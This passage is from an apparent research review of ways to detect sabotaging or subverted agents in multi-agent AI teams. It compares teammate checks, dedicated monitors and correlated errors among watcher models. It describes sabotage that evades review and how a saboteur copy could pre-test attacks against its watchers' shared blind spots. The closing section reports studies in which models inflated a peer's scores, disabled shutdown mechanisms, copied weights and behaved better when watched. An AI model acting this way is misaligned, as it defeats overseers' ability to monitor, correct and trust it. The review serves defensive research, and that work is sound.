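Output clearly improved after teams noticed the Reneger, but not after they noticed the Disruptor. The other players could not talk Player 2 into changing its behaviour, so they had to work around it. In almost half of the corrections aimed at the Reneger's failures, the speaker changed its own plan. Heo and colleagues argue that a team recovers when one message both names the culprit and explains the problem. They may be right, but problems that are easy to explain may also be easy to work around.

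Telling the honest players to identify who was causing a breakdown helped against the Disruptor, but it reduced the output of fully honest teams by 37.5%. If one team in a hundred contained a saboteur, the 99 honest teams would together lose as much as 37 teams normally produce, so the instruction would be worthwhile only if it prevented more damage than that in the remaining team. Challenger did far less harm to a fully honest coding team, perhaps because the coders took turns, while the cooks had to keep working as they watched each other.

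Observing behaviour also takes time that a team may not have. In *The Subtle Art of Defection* (2026), agents draw on a shared resource, and teammates can recognise an uncooperative agent by how it uses that resource. Cooperative groups survived all 12 rounds, but uncooperative behaviour could make a group collapse within one to seven rounds, and a group that collapses in the first round has no earlier behaviour to compare. Some of the uncooperative behaviour also went largely undetected.

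Agents that haven't been subverted can also behave suspiciously. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues put GPT-5.4 agents in a simulation where they gathered resources and talked freely. The agents' instructions didn't mention deception. Agents whose goals were fully aligned deceived each other in 28.65% of their messages, compared with 21.65% for competing agents and 19.31% for groups with mixed goals. A teammate that treated every deception as a sign of subversion would have accused the cooperative agents most often.

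### Sabotage that teammates can't detect

Contradictions are the easiest signal to use, because a teammate only has to compare two things the agent has produced, such as its reasoning and its answer, or its promise and its next action. To find faulty logic or a false fact, the teammate has to understand the task well enough to do it, or be able to run a test. To judge the agent's conduct over time, the teammate has to see what the agent does and know what normal work looks like.

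Some tactics that Xie and colleagues describe are hard to catch in any of these ways. A saboteur can steer the discussion towards a related problem that the user never asked about. Each step is then sound, so a teammate will notice only if it goes back to the original request. A saboteur can also slow the team down by repeatedly asking for more checking. This is hard to catch because the final answer may still be correct and the saboteur looks more careful than its teammates.

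Some kinds of subversion, such as a dormant backdoor or a harmful choice that looks reasonable, leave no signal in the work that teammates see. On the sepsis project, a coder might set the level of risk above which the program recommends treatment. If experts accept a range of values, a saboteur could choose the highest, which leaves the most patients untreated, and defend it with accurate citations. Teammates would find no contradictions or false claims in its argument, and a single choice forms no pattern. A teammate would have grounds to object only if it weighed the harm to patients itself, and even then it couldn't infer sabotage, because an honest coder might have made the same choice.

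An agent could also write a perfect module and separately copy the project's passwords to an outside server. Reviewing the module would not reveal the theft. Someone would have to look at the agent's network traffic, which is more likely to be the job of a monitor outside the team.

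## Dedicated monitors that watch the whole team

A dedicated monitor has no other task, so watching the other agents doesn't slow down the team's work as it did in the kitchen experiment. It can also read every message. Suppose a saboteur tells one coder that the patients' records use American dates and tells another that they use European ones. Only someone who reads both conversations can see the contradiction. An operator can also give a monitor access to data that teammates can't see, such as the agents' activations or network traffic.

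These advantages should make a dedicated monitor better than a teammate at spotting subversion. The evidence for this is less clear, partly because some of the best-known results measure how well the team performs after a defence is applied, rather than how often the monitor correctly identifies the subverted agent.

### AgentXposed: profiling and questioning suspects

Xie and colleagues built a monitor, AgentXposed, to catch saboteurs that hide their intent behind cooperative behaviour. It uses the agents' public role descriptions, messages and tool use, but not their system prompts. It works in three stages:

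1. A language model gives each agent a personality profile, with a score from 1 to 10 on each of six traits. The traits come from HEXACO, a model of human personality that includes honesty and humility.
2. The monitor updates the scores as the team works. If an agent's scores move by more than one point on average, the monitor starts to question it.
3. The questions follow the Reid technique, a method for interrogating criminal suspects. They are indirect, and each depends on the agent's earlier answers. The monitor identifies saboteurs by how far their scores have moved.

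Xie and colleagues tested this on records of teams answering MMLU exam questions. Each team had one saboteur using one of four hidden tactics. In layered teams, an analyst at the top split up the task, specialists solved the parts and a validator checked them. Centralised teams sent everything through a coordinator, and decentralised teams discussed and voted as equals. The ranges in the table cover the four tactics.

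| Team structure | Saboteurs caught | Accusations that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Layered | 64% to 78% | 78% to 84% |
| Centralised | 60% to 75% | 75% to 81% |
| Decentralised | 56% to 74% | 76% to 82% |

The differences between structures are small enough to be due to chance, and the kind of saboteur affected detection more. In every structure, AgentXposed was best at catching hidden saboteurs that kept arguing for an inferior answer, and worst at catching those that only slowed the team down. Saboteurs that didn't try to hide were even easier to catch, with detection rates of up to 95%.

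The saboteurs that wasted time might have been easier to catch by counting tokens. In decentralised teams, they lowered accuracy on MMLU only from 85% to 83%, but they increased the text the team used from about 6,500 tokens per question to 10,900. A token counter would have detected the increase without judging any agent's personality, though it couldn't have distinguished a saboteur from an honest agent that was too thorough.

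The paper doesn't report a false alarm rate, but its percentages are consistent with tests of 80 saboteurs each, with the monitor wrongly accusing 12 to 16 honest agents in each test. If each saboteur had three honest teammates, the false alarm rate was 5% to 7%. At those rates, if only one team in a hundred had a saboteur, about 3% of accusations would be correct.

AgentXposed had mixed results when two other groups tested it on attacks it wasn't designed for, although it doesn't learn from examples of attacks and so might be expected to cope with new ones. Both groups used a version that expels the agents it accuses. In tests by Zhou and colleagues on GPT-4o-mini, it reduced the share of agents that gave wrong answers after a memory attack from 38% to 25%, but on school maths problems that share rose from 18% to 36%. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PropGuard*, also found that AgentXposed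 made teams worse at maths, in all four of the layouts they tried. Neither group reported which agents the monitor expelled. Both were promoting competing defences, but it is still a poor sign that a monitor could do more harm than the attack.

Expelling an agent can hurt a team's performance even when the accusation is correct. In Xie and colleagues' tests, expulsion improved accuracy on knowledge and arithmetic questions, by about 10 percentage points in several cases, but reduced it on programming tasks in all three structures. Reminding the suspect of its role and the user's goal improved programming results by 2 to 4 points, perhaps because the team kept all its members.

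### Outside supervisors and the 95% figure

In *Among Us*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared outside supervisors with defences that used only the team's own members. They started with five honest models, all versions of Qwen2.5-7B, and added a malicious one. To make it malicious, they gave it a harmful prompt, altered its activations, trained it on bad answers or rewarded it for giving them.

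The models worked together in eight ways. In two, a router sent each question to one model. In two others, the models debated or gave each other feedback. The remaining four combined the models' predictions or merged their weights. Across these systems, malicious models lowered reasoning performance by 7.12% and safety performance by 7.94% on average. Performance fell most with routers, by 13.8% on average, presumably because the malicious model sometimes answered alone.

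The researchers then added a supervisor to the routers and the discussion systems. It scored every model's first answer and disabled the lowest-scoring models before the models could work together. The supervisor was either an ordinary language model acting as a judge or a reward model, which developers normally use to score answers during training. According to the paper's abstract, these strategies recovered 95.31% of the initial performance.

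That figure is the system's score with the defence divided by its score before the malicious model joined, so it isn't a detection rate. For example, one router scored 0.568 on a safety test, 0.368 after a malicious model joined, and 0.541 with a supervisor. The last score is 95% of the first, but that ratio doesn't measure how often the supervisor disabled the malicious model or how often it disabled an honest one. A supervisor that always disables the lowest scorer would disable an honest model in a team with no malicious one.

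A system can even appear to recover without any defence. The debating models got 65.3% of maths questions right before the malicious model joined and 65.9% afterwards, which would count as a 101% recovery.

The table shows average recovery in these tests, calculated from the scores in the paper. Any score above the initial one counts as 100%, which gives averages close to the published ones.

| System | No defence | Members only | Language model judge | Reward model |
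|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routers | 76% | 88% | 97% | 96% |
| Debate and feedback | 91% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

Doing nothing scores about 84% across both kinds of system, so the defences achieved much less than 95.31% suggests. That figure also seems to include the defence without a supervisor, because the paper gives 96.8% for the two defences with a supervisor and 4.5 points less for the members alone, and the average of all three is 95.3%.

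The supervisors' advantage came entirely from the routers, where "members only" involved no peer monitoring. One router chose at random between its two preferred models, and the other moved to its second choice when it was unsure of its first. In the debate and feedback systems, the members voted on which models looked suspicious, and they did as well as the supervisors. The conditions were good for peer monitoring because the members voted before the discussion began, when the malicious model had no chance to persuade them.

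Neither the supervisors nor the voters learned from examples of malicious models. The researchers tested them on the two most damaging kinds, the model with altered activations and the one rewarded for bad answers. The second was easy for the reward model to detect, because the researchers had trained that malicious model to get low scores from what appears to be the same reward model. A saboteur trained to write wrong answers that score well would be a harder test. Even with these defences, average recovery on the safety test was only 89%.

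### Tracing bad content back to its source

A supervisor that scores first answers can't see how a false claim spreads later. PropGuard tries to reconstruct this from the messages:

1. It draws a map with a point for each agent in each round. Lines connect an agent to itself in the next round and to any agent that used its message.
2. A small neural network scores every reply for risk and picks the three most suspicious points.
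3. A language model called the inspector starts from those points and follows the lines. It reads messages, memories and tool results, and decides at each step which point to add or whether to stop.
4. Another model judges whether each point on the resulting trail is harmful. A harmful point that no other harmful point leads to is treated as a source.
5. The system corrects the sources and reruns the work that depended on them.

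On the sepsis team, a monitor could use the map to trace an honest coder's faulty code back to the saboteur's false note about the record format. The file history wouldn't show that connection.

Yan and colleagues describe a similar case in which attackers had poisoned some agents' memories. The three points that PropGuard first flagged all belonged to honest agents that the attackers had misled. The inspector traced the messages back and found every real attacker, but it also listed one honest agent as a source. This mistake did little harm because PropGuard only made that agent redo its answer, but it would have been more serious in a system that expelled suspects.

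### A teammate's view compared with a whole-team view

Yan and colleagues also tested two defences from Huang and colleagues under the same attacks. Challenger relies on teammates, while Inspector uses a separate reviewer. The table shows the share of agents the attack had succeeded against after three rounds, in randomly connected teams running on GPT-4o-mini.

| Attack | No defence | Challenger | Inspector | PropGuard |
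|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading prompts, commonsense | 45% | 49% | 36% | 18% |
| Misleading prompts, MMLU | 44% | 49% | 39% | 12% |
| Misleading prompts, maths | 27% | 37% | 41% | 6% |
| Malicious tool results | 48% | 35% | 13% | 7% |
| Poisoned memories | 46% | 43% | 25% | 8% |

The separate reviewer did better than the teammates on every task except maths, where both made things worse. PropGuard did much better than either. It used GPT-4o-mini to judge and repair the agents' work, so it didn't depend on a monitor more capable than the team. Its view of the whole team probably helped, as did its training on simulated attacks and its ability to rerun work after finding a problem, but the comparison can't separate these effects.

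Four general safety filters, which judged one message or agent state at a time, also did worse than PropGuard. The best of them left 22% of agents compromised after the memory attack, compared with PropGuard's 8%. A monitor that sees only one agent at a time can miss harm that is divided among several agents. Collusion detectors face the same problem.

The researchers trained the inspector only on randomly connected teams, and it then worked in chains, trees and stars without retraining. This is good evidence that it can handle new team layouts, but it doesn't show whether it can handle new kinds of attack. The researchers measured how many of the true sources PropGuard found, but gave no false alarm rate for honest agents.

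A monitor can watch the whole team without much extra computation. Zhou and colleagues' INFA-Guard also analyses a map of messages, but it uses a small neural network for most of the work. It added only about 7% to the text that the team's models read, far less than Inspector did. Without retraining, it reduced the share of compromised agents from 21% to 9% in teams of 20 and from 17% to 9% in teams of 50.

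A whole-team view requires one operator to have access to everything. PropGuard reads agents' memories and tool results as well as their messages, so it couldn't fully cover a team whose members belong to different organisations and don't share that information.

### Looking inside the agents

An agent's activations may reveal an attack that its messages conceal. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, present a detector called AcMAS that looks for this. It records the activations in the model's last layer as the agent finishes each response. This gives a long list of numbers, h. The researchers collect these lists from runs with no attack, scale them to the same length and average them to get a normal profile, μ. They then score each new response by

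δ = 1 − cos(h, μ),

where cos measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. A response that matches the profile exactly scores 0. The detector flags an agent when its score exceeds 0.12.

The tests covered misleading prompts, malicious tool results and poisoned memories. The researchers compared AcMAS with G-Safeguard, an older detector that analyses a map of messages. Some teams worked in fixed rounds, while in others each agent acted whenever it had a task ready.

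| Detector | Timing | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AcMAS | Fixed rounds | 93% to 95% | 4% to 6% |
| AcMAS | Own pace | 92% to 94% | 5% to 7% |
| G-Safeguard | Fixed rounds | 78% to 82% | 20% to 26% |
| G-Safeguard | Own pace | 49% to 55% | 45% to 50% |

G-Safeguard did barely better than chance when agents worked at their own pace, as they often do in coding teams. It is designed for messages that arrive in regular rounds, while AcMAS examines each agent separately and doesn't need information about who talks to whom. PropGuard's map also assumes rounds, so it may have the same weakness.

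Among the dedicated monitors here with both error rates reported, AcMAS has the best rates, but they are still too high when attacks are rare. If one response in a hundred came from a subverted agent, 12% to 19% of AcMAS's flags would be correct. PeerGuard, which relies on teammates instead of a dedicated monitor, had similar error rates in its easier tests, though only against simple backdoors.

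The detector builds its profile from normal runs, so it doesn't have to learn what each attack looks like. But Xu and colleagues still needed examples of attacks to tune its threshold, which they set on separate data to balance missed attacks against false alarms. A threshold of 0.08 raised false alarms to 12%, and one of 0.16 missed 15% of attacks. The detector also became less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of task until the researchers added some normal runs of those tasks to its profile.

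One version of the detector updates its normal profile with responses that seemed safe, so an attacker who knows about the detector might try to shift that profile gradually. Xu and colleagues leave such attacks to future work.

It is also unclear whether AcMAS detects subversion or only exposure to malicious instructions. The activations at the end of a response reflect everything the agent has read, so AcMAS, like a search for attack phrases, might flag an honest agent that read a malicious instruction and refused it. A useful test would include many such agents.

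AcMAS can also try to correct an agent instead of expelling it, by moving its activations back towards the normal profile and having it write the response again. Teams produced a final output in 96% to 100% of these runs, compared with 68% to 90% when G-Safeguard isolated suspects. These figures don't measure whether the output was right, but they show how much a team can depend on a suspected member.

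Like the confidence probe in CP-WBFT, AcMAS needs the model's activations, which mostly limits it to open-weight models.

### Uncertainty before an agent acts

Some monitors look for signs that an agent is about to make a mistake. *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Barbi, Yoran and Geva, 2025) tested such monitors in a game based on *Guess Who?*. In one version, one agent knows what the target person looks like and another has descriptions of all the candidates. They have to exchange information before the first agent names someone, which ends the game.

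Whenever an agent writes a suspect's number, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The monitor measures how spread out these probabilities are, mainly through their entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p.

The entropy is 1 bit if an agent considers two suspects equally likely, 3.3 bits if it considers ten equally likely, and zero if it is certain. The monitor predicts the team's chance of winning from such measures and the number of turns taken. If that chance is too low, the game restarts before the agent can act.

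With Qwen2.5-72B, the team won 59.8% of games without the monitor and 72.2% when the monitor could restart the conversation up to twice for each agent. A deliberately poor choice of monitor raised the win rate only to 62.0%, so extra attempts alone don't explain the improvement. The largest gain in the game was 17.4 percentage points, with Llama 3.1 70B.

In a separate game about sharing a stock of fish, the monitor raised the survival rate of Qwen1.5-110B teams from 35% to 55%. That test used only 20 starting conditions, and the uncertainty was about 20 points either way.

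The researchers read 50 of the alarms to see what had set them off. In 48% of cases an agent had shared false information, and in another 28% it had repeated itself, lost track of its role or forgotten something. They found no clear problem in the remaining 24%, which may have been false alarms. This suggests a precision of about 76% in a game where the teams often failed anyway. The paper gives no detection rate or false alarm rate.

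The monitor also worked on games it hadn't seen, including games with 6 or 14 suspects after training on games with 10. But Barbi and colleagues didn't test it on attacks or subverted agents. They use "rogue" to mean an agent that is confused and may ruin the team's work. A saboteur set on a particular wrong answer may show very little uncertainty, and the monitor could instead flag an honest teammate confused by what the saboteur has told it.

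## Shared errors among copies of one model

An operator who doesn't trust a single monitor could run five and act when any one raises a flag. A team of nine agents could offer similar protection without separate monitors, since eight teammates could notice that the ninth has been subverted. In both cases, an extra watcher helps only if it catches attacks that the others miss, and copies of one model may all miss the same ones.

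Suppose each of five watchers misses 20% of attacks. If their misses are independent, all five miss an attack 0.032% of the time (0.2⁵). Now suppose all five run on one model that can't recognise 15% of attacks however often it looks. If each watcher also misses about 6% of the other attacks by chance, its overall miss rate is still about 20%, but all five miss at least 15% of attacks.

| Watchers | All miss, if misses are independent | All miss, with a shared blind spot |
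|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 15.3% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 15.02% |
| 5 | 0.032% | 15.00% |

With the shared blind spot, four extra watchers reduce missed attacks only from 20% to 15%, and more would not help. An operator who tested the watchers one at a time would measure a 20% miss rate whether or not they shared the blind spot. To find out whether they share it, the operator would have to give every watcher the same attacks and count how often they all failed.

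Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures this kind of loss with a formula from survey statistics. If φ is the average correlation between the errors of k watchers, together they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent watchers. When φ is 0, five watchers are worth five, and when φ is 1, they are worth one. In the example with the blind spot, φ is 0.71 and the five are worth about 1.3.

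Copies can also share false alarms. The 85% precision from three checks in the group chat example assumed that the checks made independent mistakes. If the model wrongly flags the same 1% of harmless messages every time, and one message in a thousand is harmful, precision can't exceed about 9% however many copies recheck the flags. Independent false alarms are also a problem if a single flag is enough to act on, because they add up. Five independent watchers that each flag 5% of harmless messages would together flag 23% of them.

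### Identical choices

Copies of one model often make the same choice even when many other choices would work. In an early version of an experiment where agents built a game together, Anthropic found that 18 of 30 agents named their branch (a separate line of work in the shared code) "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop where nobody had suggested a subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

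Other agents had to create something impressive, and over half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents could talk to each other, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures. In another test, agents sharing a job queue all sent requests so often that, in one run, the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests.

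Anthropic's explanation is that agents differ only in their model, context and surrounding software, so agents that match in all three will act alike. It expects more variety in real use, where agents have different histories and don't all run on Claude. Agents on a coding team share a model and software but work on different files, so they fall between these two cases.

Copies of one model can make the same harmless choice, such as a branch name, without sharing every failure. In the PeerGuard tests, two agents with the same backdoor still caught each other. But if several copies read the same suspicious file with similar instructions, an innocent explanation that satisfies one will probably satisfy the others.

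### Programs that fail together

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several people separately write versions of the same program, and a computer runs them all and uses the majority output. The method works best if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

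Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version passed 200 acceptance tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs.

The programs were individually very reliable, but two or more of them failed on the same input 1,255 times. If the failures had been independent, their individual failure rates would give about 126 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. About half of the faults involved more than one program, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed appeared in programs from different universities. For example, more than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero.

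Voting still reduced failures. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that single programs failed about 700 times per million inputs on average, while voting groups of three failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed about once per million inputs.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents from five coding tools. The 48 programs that passed the acceptance tests failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected by chance. Many made the same geometrical mistake. The task called for the smallest circle that contains three points, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

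Majority voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of this gain came from outvoting a few bad programs, one of which failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures. The worst groups still failed 419 times, presumably because at least two members made the same mistake.

### When two models are both wrong

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured shared errors on a much larger scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, HuggingFace (349 models, 12,032 questions) and Helm (71 models, 14,042 questions). For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong. This avoids treating two models as similar just because both are usually right.

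On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, errors matched 60% of the time on average, compared with a third for random errors. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random errors.

Kim and colleagues then estimated what makes a pair of models agree on errors. On HuggingFace, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, but two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13.5 points more often than two average models. The same difference in accuracy added about 5 points on HuggingFace.

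They found a similar pattern when 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. The errors of two average models from different developers, measured against human ratings, correlated at about 0.65. More accurate models again had more similar errors, but the effect of a shared developer was too small to distinguish from zero.

Choosing a better model could therefore make each watcher more accurate but also make the watchers' errors more alike. However, accurate models may agree on errors partly because the questions they still miss have especially tempting wrong answers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers the same, although some are closer to being right.

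### Judges that favour similar models

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA, which also uses the probability that each model gives to each answer. It compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

The observed agreement, c_obs, is the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. For each question, this means multiplying the two models' probabilities for every option and adding up the results, and then averaging over all the questions. The expected agreement is

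c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)r,

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer. The term r is the chance that two random wrong answers match, so it is one third when a question has three wrong options. A κ of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means that they always agree.

For example, two of the watchers with the blind spot each judge 80% of attacks correctly. There is only one way to be wrong, so r is 1 and c_exp is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. The two watchers actually agree on 90.6% of attacks, which gives a κ of 0.71.

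Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether free-text answers from 39 models were right. The judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because the similar models were also more accurate, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be right and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though the small Qwen model had scored lower than the Llama model on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% compared with 51%).

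This suggests that a reviewer is likely to approve a mistake it would have made itself. On a team of copies, an honest coder's errors may pass review more easily. It's less clear that a saboteur's deliberate errors would, since an honest copy of the same model may be able to recognize that the code is wrong.

The researchers also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. The mistakes of more accurate models were more alike. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions.

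### Newer tests

Later work has largely confirmed that different models share errors. In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined pairs of models from a set of 18, spanning six families. For each pair, they used the other 16 models to estimate how hard each question was and how tempting each wrong option was. The pairs still failed together, and chose the same wrong option, more often than those estimates could explain.

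Kohli tested nine models from seven developers on judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. By the formula, an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of these errors may be defensible readings. But a separate task, choosing the better of two responses, gave a similar result, equivalent to 2.0 independent judges.

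The same problem appears in numerical estimates. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports correlations of about 0.65 between 15 models' errors on rough estimates, after limiting the influence of extreme values. Mistakes in the answer key were not the main cause of these correlations.

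Studies agree less about whether stronger models fail more alike. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and recorded which tests each program failed. Programs failed the same tests far more often than expected by chance, especially on unusual inputs such as the largest allowed value. But the stronger models' failures were less like those of other models, the opposite of the trend Kim and Goel found.

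The difference may come from the task, because a multiple-choice question has a fixed list of wrong answers while a program can go wrong in many ways. Spotting sabotage in a codebase is probably more like the programming test, so the convergence seen on exam questions may not apply.

### Mixing model families

If copies share errors, the obvious remedy is to use watchers from different model families. Four studies compared models or programs from the same source with ones from different sources. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) measured the similarity between models' answers to open-ended questions. People's answers to the same questions scored 0.657 on the same scale.

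| Study | Measure | Same source | Different sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Same wrong answer when both err, HuggingFace | 54% (same developer and architecture) | 40% |
| Ron and colleagues | Pairs of faulty programs that failed on exactly the same inputs | 65% (same coding tool) | 55% |
| Nogueira and colleagues | Share of the possible gain from voting that five programs achieved | 24% (same model) | 44% |
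| *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* | Similarity of open-ended answers | 0.857 (same model) | 0.750 |

Mixing models helped on all four measures, but none came close to independence. On the rough estimates, models from the same family weren't measurably more correlated than others. The similarity scores for open-ended answers are also hard to interpret. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported strikingly similar responses from different models, but *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that much of the similarity arises because the models are answering the same prompt. Some similarity remains after allowing for that.

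A different brand doesn't guarantee a different model. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, although they knew of no public connection between the two.

Mixing models can also mean adding weaker ones. On one of Kohli's datasets, the best judge was right 84% of the time and the panel of nine only 78%, because weaker judges outvoted it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that juries from several developers did not clearly beat the best single judge on any of seven sets of questions. In Nogueira and colleagues' tests, groups of five programs from one model were more reliable than mixed groups, 94% to 91%, even though voting improved the single-model groups less. This was presumably because more of them came from strong models.

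These results mostly concern majority votes. If one flag is enough to raise an alarm, a weak watcher can't cancel a strong one's detection, though it can still add false alarms. Suppose the operator keeps one of the five watchers and adds one from another family. The new watcher misses 30% of attacks overall, and 60% of those in the first model's blind spot. Together the two miss about 10% of attacks, compared with 15% for five copies of the better model. The result depends mainly on the 60% figure, which an operator would have to measure. Using a second family can also require sending private code or patient records to another company, and setting a separate alarm threshold for each model.

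The Cooperative AI Foundation recommends that monitors always be different models from the agents they watch, ideally from a different family, which is unusual in practice. It worries that something in a shared environment, such as a backdoor trigger on a web page, could subvert many copies of a model at once. A reviewer that runs on the same model as the coder and reads the same page could be subverted along with it. This is a good reason to mix model families even if doing so barely improves detection, although an ordinary planted instruction might still work on models from both families.

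### From exam questions to sabotage

A watcher deciding whether a teammate has been subverted can only answer yes or no. Two watchers that are both wrong about the same case must have given the same wrong answer, so Kim and colleagues' measure would always be 100%. Detection depends more on how often both are wrong at once, which the paper's averages don't measure.

Watchers also fail for different reasons than models taking an exam. A model usually gets an exam question wrong because it lacks a fact or reasons badly, while a coder on the sepsis project might miss sabotage because it never ran the assembled program. Copies with different assignments might look in different places, so their mistakes might be less similar than on an exam. But if no watcher can see the evidence, replacing some of them with another model won't help. In a test closer to sabotage, *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*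 (Jha, 2026) found that mixing model families didn't measurably improve detection of backdoors planted in code, and that the skill of the individual models mattered more.

The largest difference is that a saboteur can choose attacks that exploit what a particular model overlooks, whereas nobody writes exam questions to do that. A saboteur that is a copy of its watchers could review its own sabotage as they would and discard any attack it flagged. This would not help it if the watchers' misses were independent. But with the blind spot from the first example, 75% of the attacks that passed one such review would be invisible to every copy, as would 98% of those that passed two.

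The saboteur can't test its attacks as easily on a model it doesn't run on. In the same example, the watcher from another family would still catch 40% of the attacks that no copy can detect, provided the saboteur couldn't test its attacks on that model. An outside attacker with access to both models could search for attacks that neither detects.

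## Teammates that protect one another or collude

An agent that approves a teammate's sabotage may have missed it, and copies of one model often miss the same things. It may also have noticed the sabotage and let it pass to protect its teammate, or the two may have agreed on the sabotage beforehand. In all three cases, the record shows only that one agent wrote bad code and another approved it.

An operator can measure leniency by changing the consequences of a review. Suppose a reviewer approves 20% of sabotaged modules when its verdict has no consequences, and 50% when it knows that a rejection would get the agent that wrote the module shut down. The reviewer's failure to notice sabotage accounts for the 20%, and leniency accounts for the other 30 percentage points. Testing one reviewer alone can't establish collusion, because colluding agents adjust to what each other does.

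Failing to notice subversion and protecting a teammate also need different remedies. A reviewer from another model family might catch problems the first reviewer missed, but it could be just as likely to withhold a report that would get the agent under review shut down.

### Reviewers that protect a peer from shutdown

In spring 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested whether AI models would be lenient toward other AI agents. The journalist Jeremy Kahn reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the researchers gave models routine jobs at a fictional company, such as grading another agent's work or managing a server that held that agent's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). If the model did its job faithfully, the company would shut down the other agent, and nobody asked the model to prevent this.

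The study first tested seven models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. The later conference version, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, adds Claude Opus 4.5. All eight protected the other agent in at least some trials. Between them, the models inflated its scores, disabled the shutdown mechanism, copied its weights to another server, and behaved better when they thought someone was watching.

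The researchers also varied the two agents' shared history. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up by the same team, reproduces the notes a model read about its peer. The notes describe 47 rounds of games that test trust and give the peer a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

Some models protected a friendly peer almost every time. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied the peer's weights in up to 97%. According to Gizmodo's *LLMs Will Protect Each Other if Threatened, Study Finds*, GLM-4.7 misrepresented a peer's performance most consistently. The seven original models also protected peers that had treated them badly, though less than they protected friendly peers.

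Claude Haiku 4.5 refused the job more often than any other model and told the user why, calling the shutdown "unethical" and "harmful". On a team, an open refusal does less damage than an inflated score, because the operator knows that nobody has done the review.

The researchers measured score inflation by subtraction:

inflation rate = share of scores inflated when a low score means shutdown − share inflated when nobody mentions shutdown.

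If a model inflated 60% of scores under threat of shutdown and 10% otherwise, its rate would be the difference, 50 percentage points. A careless grader would inflate scores equally often in both conditions and get a rate of zero, so the rate measures leniency rather than failure to notice faults.

Having a peer also made most models more protective of themselves. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials on average with a peer present, compared with 1% without one. In a separate experiment, *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* by Yang found that mentioning a peer raised the rate of self-preservation from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash. But the tendency isn't universal. Of the four models Yang tested, some overrode the shutdown strategically, some refused on moral grounds, and some complied fully.

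### Loyalty or reluctance to do harm

Critics quoted in Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) argue that the results may come from the experiment's design, and that the models may have recognised that they were in a simulation. Others object that the term "peer preservation" makes the models sound human. Yujin Potter, one of the researchers, replied that the term describes an outcome and doesn't imply a motive.

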